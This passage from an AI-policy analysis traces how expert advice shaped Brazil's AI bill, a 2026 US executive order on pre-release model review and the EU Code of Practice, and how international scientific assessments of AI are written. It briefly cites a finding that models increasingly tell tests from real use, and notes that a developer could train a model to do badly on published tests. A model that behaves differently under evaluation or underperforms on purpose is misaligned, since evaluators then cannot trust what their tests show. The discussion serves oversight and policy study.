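According to a later Senado Federal committee report, the bill used the jurists' draft "em grande medida" (to a large extent). This is unusually good evidence for both the text test and the reasons test, because legislators credited the experts with specific wording that readers can compare with the bill. California's legislature, by contrast, praised its working group for "sound principles".

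The rivals test is less favourable. A commentary on the Brazilian news site RedeGN describes the jurists' draft as strongly inspired by the EU's proposed AI Act. Some of its content therefore came from officials in Brussels, who credited the High-Level Expert Group with several of their own requirements. The jurists still had to decide what to adopt. One of the competing bills had already passed the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, and the Senate could have worked from that text if the jurists had never met.

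A temporary Senate committee took over the bill in 2023, with Senator Eduardo Gomes in charge of the text. In a version that he presented in 2024, Gomes sorted AI systems by risk and attached duties to each level. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, lists two of them:

- Algorithmic impact assessments, which examine how a system could affect people
- Governance measures, such as steps to prevent discriminatory bias

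Technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry lobbied against the bill, and right-wing senators resisted it. A second article in Brasil de Fato names Google and Meta among the opponents. The committee tried and failed to vote on Gomes's report.

Gomes made at least one large concession before the committee tried again. Congresso em Foco reported that he proposed decentralised regulation to spare the sector the bureaucracy he thought a central agency might bring. Such a change can weaken or strengthen a duty without changing its wording. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. A banking regulator checking the bank's impact assessment may know far more about credit than a central AI agency would, but it may also be less interested in discrimination.

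The committee approved the bill after party leaders reached a deal, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. Brasil de Fato (2024) counted almost 200 amendments to the bill before it passed. The Senado Federal's tracking page shows that senators filed amendments 243 and 244 on the day of the vote.

After two years of lobbying and rewriting, the bill the Senate passed still sorted systems by risk and set rules for each type, which was the approach of the European proposal that had inspired the jurists. Individual duties are harder to credit to the jurists. The rules on bias, for example, could have come from them, directly from the European proposal, or from Gomes's negotiations. The bill still had to go through the Chamber of Deputies before it could become law.

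### Two American panels

The United States has had a permanent federal panel on AI, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, since the early 2020s. Congress required the Secretary of Commerce to establish it under a January 2021 law, now in the U.S. Code (*National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*). The committee advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office on subjects including competitiveness, the workforce, accountability and legal rights, and must report at least every three years. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9414* notes that Congress exempted it from section 14 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, under which most committees expire after two years unless the government renews them.

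The committee produced plenty of advice under President Biden. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* page includes recommendations from late 2023 on government purchasing of AI, on institutions to support safer systems, and on better monitoring of risks through "adverse event reporting" (reports of harm that an AI system has caused). California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both made incident reporting a duty in 2025. Many other people had proposed it by then, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the committee influenced either text.

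When the presidency changed, the committee tried to start again with the new administration. On 28 January 2025 it voted for a draft report covering ten areas of policy, according to Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The members made promoting American competitiveness their first priority, which suited President Trump's view of AI. They may have chosen it for that reason, but competitiveness had also been part of the committee's legal mandate from the beginning.

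In July 2026 the committee still existed, at least formally. NIST, the standards agency that staffs the committee, said on its page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* that no meetings were scheduled and that a list of members was available by email request. NIST was also inviting nominations, and warned candidates that the government might ask them about topics in the administration's AI Action Plan.

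The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board lost its members much faster. President Biden's 2023 executive order had called for a board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department's acting secretary issued a memo ending all memberships on its advisory committees. Pandagle's *DHS Director Puts a Stop on All Advisory Committee Membership* lists the AI board among those affected. The memo gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as a reason, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

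A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) acknowledged that every president has a right to new advisers but called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" because no replacements were ready. Bloomberg Government reported that the department later formally closed three panels, left about a dozen without members, and refilled its general advisory council with new people, including former New York mayor Rudy Giuliani. NPR (2026) reported that the administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees by July 2026.

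### Who set the terms of the June 2026 order

President Trump took a hands-off approach to AI until 2026. Then Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could exploit security flaws in software unusually fast, and the White House drafted an order on examining such models before release.

The companies that the order would affect took part in preparing it. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed it with the White House, according to Gold and Holmes (2026) in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. One draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release, but some companies preferred 14 days.

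Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had warned him that the review could slow AI down, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*.

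On 2 June Trump signed a version of the order with a 30-day limit. The draft had set 90 days and some companies wanted 14, so the limit moved about 79% of the way towards their position. The clearinghouse for security flaws, another large part of the draft, kept the same structure, according to PPC Land. The change on the point the companies had disputed came shortly after their leaders reportedly complained, and the President's public reason matched their argument. Officials could have chosen 30 days for other reasons, but the evidence that companies influenced the order is much better than any evidence that a panel did.

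The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is the closest thing to a link with an advisory body. Sacks had left his White House post earlier in 2026 to join it, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). *White House Announces New Members of President’s Council on Science and Technology* (Zeitzer, 2026) lists him as one of its two chairs, and NewsX names Zuckerberg as a member, along with the heads of Oracle and Nvidia. But the reported conversations were private appeals to the President, and none of these accounts describes a council meeting, vote or report on the order. Zuckerberg runs a company that develops AI models, so he was acting more like a stakeholder than an impartial expert. Sacks had reportedly told officials earlier that he could live with the order, which is why the delay surprised them.

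The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives no advisory committee a role. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Several departments must design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". Companies can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can get the model well before the public does.

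The order also left its most important technical choices for later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it does not define a covered frontier model. The intelligence agency therefore had to set the threshold, whereas the 2023 order had published a numerical one.

The US government had its own technical experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit that had been testing models and publishing the results. In June officials told it to stop publishing while they implemented the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the order had given the centre's job to a new group. OpenAI and other companies argued for keeping the centre's powers, so they did not simply want less scrutiny.

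### What the government has withheld

On 4 August the White House showed the finished framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and decided not to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported an industry objection that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

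The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. It complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the review has no oversight from Congress, the public or technical experts outside the executive branch. The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but the AI researcher Marcus, who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

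On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the government's list of what it withheld.

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding it |
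|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential internal advice |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | Confidential internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners for a model | 46 pages | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

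The first message about trusted partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework. Even without the messages' contents, the dates show that officials were approving who could use a new model before they had finished writing the rules for those approvals.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its cyberattack tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn what the agencies worry about. A White House spokesperson told reporters that the government would not necessarily publish even unclassified material, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. Publishing the duties a company accepts when it volunteers seems less likely to harm national security.

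The secrecy makes it almost impossible to judge who influenced the framework. Researchers can compare the signed order with the 90-day draft that Politico obtained, but the framework has no public draft, final text, list of participants or statement of reasons, so there is little evidence to which any of the four tests can be applied. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would normally have required a formal committee to leave a public record, but private talks with companies leave far less evidence.

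Critics also dispute whether the framework is voluntary. Formally it is, because the order rules out any mandatory licence. Just Security adds that the President could not have created one without authority from a statute, which the order does not invoke. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also treats it as licensing in practice, and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

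But the administration has separately made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, so companies may not feel free to refuse a review. OpenAI submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If other leading developers also submit their models, the unpublished seven-page framework could affect the release of new models more than many published regulations do.

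### Whether drafting lasts longer than commenting

The Brazilian case suggests that more of the experts' advice survives when they write the text themselves. Once Pacheco had introduced the bill, an opponent of its risk levels had to persuade other senators to remove them. An adviser who only comments must instead persuade somebody to add an idea. The American committee recommended adverse event reporting in 2023, but it had no bill in which to include the recommendation and no power to issue a rule.

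It also matters how close the text is to becoming law. Australia's guardrails were written down, but only in a consultation paper, which a minister can drop with an announcement. Brazil's Senate had to vote on its bill, so senators who wanted to drop it would have had to do so publicly or keep postponing the vote.

But the jurists also had a sponsor who stayed in office, and that could explain the difference on its own. Pacheco, who sponsored their draft in 2023, still led the Senate when it voted in December 2024, while Husic had left his post by the time Australia made its decision. With so few cases, there is no way to tell whether Brazil's experts did better because they drafted the bill or because its sponsor kept his job. Drafting probably doesn't deserve all the credit, since thirteen experts wrote every version of the EU's Code of Practice and their check on third-party datasets was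 still dropped.

### Political priorities and the quality of advice

The acting secretary of Homeland Security removed the members of every advisory committee on the same day. A government may reject expert advice because the advice is poor, but that cannot explain these removals, since the memo applied equally to committees that may have given excellent advice and those that may have wasted money. The new administration wanted different advisers, or fewer of them.

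Australia is a harder case, because businesses objected partly to the quality of the guardrails. If the guardrails would have slowed useful AI without making anyone much safer, the government was right to drop them. But a government that still wanted binding rules could have cut the ten guardrails to five, or limited them to hospitals and banks. Instead it dropped all ten and relied on existing law. That looks more like a change in what the government wanted than a judgment about the details, and it happened without a change of governing party.

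Priorities can also change back. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked less than 17 months earlier. By most accounts, the administration returned to the idea of examining models early because Mythos had shown what such models could do to the world's software and banks were alarmed.

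## Do international scientific assessments reach binding rules?

The two main international assessments of AI review evidence and leave rules to governments, so any influence they have on binding law is indirect. The better established one is the International AI Safety Report. Several of its contributors helped write the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code's first six safety commitments do not cite the report. The other assessment comes from a United Nations (UN) panel, which published its first findings in July 2026, when the AI Act, the Code and California's SB 53 already existed.

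### Who writes the assessments

Governments initiated the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, 13 months after the first. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who gave "technical feedback only" and could not make the writers change the text.

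The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes its own reports. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people. The Assembly then appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

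The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The panel's members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

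| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing experts | They nominate advisers, who do not write the text | They appoint all 40 members, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who decides the wording | More than 30 writers, led by the chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Who else can comment | Government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups | Outside experts whom the panel consults, and governments at up to two Assembly sessions a year |
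| Who provides staff | The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | The UN, with support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

Neither group of writers needs a government's approval to publish. The UN made the panel's editing staff answer to the panel, not to UN managers, on matters of substance.

### Why neither body recommends rules

The General Assembly requires the UN panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations either. This restriction is meant to keep both credible with governments that disagree about regulation. China, the EU and the United Kingdom all nominated advisers to the Report. If it recommended mandatory external audits, a government that opposed them would have a reason to attack its evidence on testing as well. The restriction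 also leaves elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable.

In practice, evidence is hard to separate from advice. The Report's first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and his colleagues limited the second to "emerging risks" from the most capable models. This was sensible because the evidence on those risks is especially uncertain and the UN panel could cover the other subjects. But a legislator who reads only the second edition will find a section on cyberattacks but none on discrimination.

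The UN panel came closer to giving advice. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls a permanent UN forum for developers, governments and scientists "one promising option" and says that a balanced approach would combine binding law with voluntary measures. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Leaving such calls to a politician protects the scientists' neutrality, but it also lets the politician decide what their evidence implies.

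### Independence from governments and support from them

Tony Oweke, who once represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages the science international bodies produce, and too little can make it irrelevant to policy. Governments support scientific bodies that respond to their priorities, but scientists are credible only if they can publish findings that governments dislike.

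In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists assess the evidence, while governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. The process takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. But a government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to reject the findings later.

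No government has to approve the UN panel's text, so none has committed itself to the findings. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say over nominations, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules and adopted a vague resolution. After the appointments, the British representative urged the members to agree on procedures for handling evidence and disagreements, and to publish them.

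Governments found it easier to agree that technology companies should not influence the panel. Oweke doubts that they prevented such influence, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. He doesn't claim that any of the four has biased the panel's work.

The climate panel's history suggests that an assessment can matter to binding law without prescribing it. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that the climate panel's reports have been closely tied to international agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for developed countries. But the UN asked the climate panel from the start to consider what a future climate convention might contain, whereas the AI panel has no treaty to prepare for. The AI panel presents its findings at a yearly Global Dialogue, whose co-chairs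 are to seek "common understandings" on priorities in 2027. Legislators can use the findings, but the resolution does not oblige anyone to respond to them.

### Looking for the Report in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice is a good place to look for the International AI Safety Report's influence, because the Report's first edition came out six months before the final Code. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out how companies should identify, analyse and reduce systemic risks. They did not cite the Report in the recitals or the first six commitments. In the seventh, they asked companies to explain how far their security measures match relevant guidance, and gave as an example a study of protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND. The RAND study is a more natural citation for a rule than the Report, because a company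 can compare its security measures with guidance more easily than with an evidence review that makes no recommendations.

The Report's second edition has sections on the four risks that every signatory must assess: biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. That edition cannot be the source of the list, because it came out seven months after the Code. The first edition could have been, but there were other possible sources. Governments had already named misuse, control and cybersecurity as concerns in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, and EU legislators had included loss of control in a recital to the AI Act.

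The overlap in people is better evidence of a connection. Bengio chaired both the Report and one of the Code's working groups. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of that group, helped plan the Report's second edition between February and July 2025, while the chairs were finishing the Code. People who have just reviewed the research on dangerous abilities can use it in a rule without citing it. Their influence would resemble what Weiss called enlightenment, but over months instead of years.

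Ideas may also have passed from the rule-makers' advisers to the assessment. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, both lead authors on California's frontier AI report, were in the writing group for the Report's second edition, which came out eight months later. The shared names show how research could have reached the Code, but not that any particular requirement came from the Report.

The UN panel does cite the Report's second edition. The table shows what some of those citations support.

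| Point in the UN panel's report | What the citation supports |
|---|---|
| Governments must decide with too little evidence or risk acting too late | A general argument about policy |
| Without independent testing, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill | A finding about oversight |
| AI systems reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics contest earlier than many experts expected | A measure of ability |
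| Criminals could misuse openly released models, which developers cannot withdraw | A description of a risk |
| Existing governance instruments are fragmented and insufficient | A judgement about current rules |

These points show one assessment influencing another, but none of them is a test, a threshold or a legal definition. The influence may eventually matter to a legislator who reads only the UN's version.

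The Report could also affect companies' duties through the Code. When signatories list the risks their models might pose, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel or other initiatives that the Office endorses for this purpose. If the Office endorsed the Report, signatories would have to consider its findings.

Signatories must also use evaluation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". Bengio and colleagues found in the Report that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a company relies on a safety test that its model can easily recognise, the AI Office could cite the Report as evidence that better methods exist or that the company's method is out of date. The Report would then affect what the company has to do without any change to the Code.

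### When clear evidence arrives too late

Both bodies warn that governments face an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and his colleagues write that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel put more weight on the danger of waiting. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it warned that clear evidence may come only when governments can no longer use it.

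One cause of delay is the time between reports. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if leading systems could complete one-hour tasks when a report came out, a year later they could complete tasks of roughly three to eight hours. Over the six years of a climate assessment, even the slower rate would multiply the task length more than a thousandfold.

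Both bodies therefore publish more often than the climate panel. Bengio's team issues shorter updates between editions and has added forecasts and scenarios. The UN panel produced its preliminary report about three months after it first met, and the United Nations (2026) has promised the first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel can also issue briefs on urgent subjects, but Oweke points out that these get less scientific scrutiny.

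Publishing assessments faster cannot supply evidence that only companies hold or reveal the effects of rules that nobody has tried. The UN panel found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, but found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues found only a small number of official frameworks for general-purpose AI, mostly about transparency and risk assessment. These gaps support the California working group's case for starting with disclosure.

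The dilemma is awkward for bodies that are allowed to offer only evidence, because more evidence does not show which mistake is worse. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A legislator could treat the same uncertain results as a reason to require such safeguards or to wait for better tests. The assessors can describe the uncertainty but are not allowed to recommend either choice.

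The ban on advice therefore does the most harm where the evidence is weakest. Few legislators would need a recommendation if researchers had proved that a model could guide a novice through every step of making a weapon, but they need experts' judgement about what to do more when the tests are inconclusive. The assessors could reduce this harm without breaking the ban by estimating what each policy would achieve if the danger proved real and what burdens it would impose if it did not.

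In a recital of the EU Code, Samwald and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data. They wanted companies to consider current trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. They were free to make this choice about how to act under uncertainty, which neither international assessment can make for governments.

### The proposal for a consensus led by researchers

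Bommasani argues that AI policy lacks a process for establishing what scientists agree on. Thousands of researchers produce evidence, and he thinks the International AI Safety Report does the best job of gathering it together. He distinguishes both tasks from forming a consensus, by which he means general agreement among experts that rests on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He doesn't want to add this task to the work on the Report, which already occupies more than a hundred people for many months.

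Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should organise the process. Researchers respect it, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He considers the international AI summits too political for the task. In 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, used one to discuss the full range of AI risks, but in 2025 her successor, JD Vance, said at another that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

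Bommasani recommends starting with pilots based on lessons from the climate panel. Its scientists meet repeatedly in working groups and try to reach agreement through argument instead of a vote. When they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, and they can record alternative interpretations. AI researchers could use a similar process to decide, for example, whether a cybersecurity test that allows only one attempt underestimates a model. A regulator would find their conclusion harder to dismiss than one scientist's comment.

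An official can fill a government-appointed panel with people who already agree with the government, but cannot do this with a conference such as NeurIPS. Support from NeurIPS would therefore be more informative than support from a minister's appointees, although the official could still quote only the convenient parts of the conference's conclusions.

Industry influence is a serious objection, because AI companies help fund NeurIPS, send many researchers to it and have people among its leaders. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. That may not be enough, because a reviewer with a conflict can usually leave a paper to someone else, but a consensus on dangerous abilities could affect every large developer. Many of the people who understand the tests best work for those companies.

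Oweke's dilemma applies here too. Bommasani says the climate panel is credible partly because governments help select its experts and set the scope of its work. NeurIPS would give researchers more independence, but governments would have less reason to feel bound by the result. Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN formed its panel, and he warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus can fragment it. If NeurIPS and the UN panel disagreed about a test, a regulator could choose whichever conclusion it preferred.
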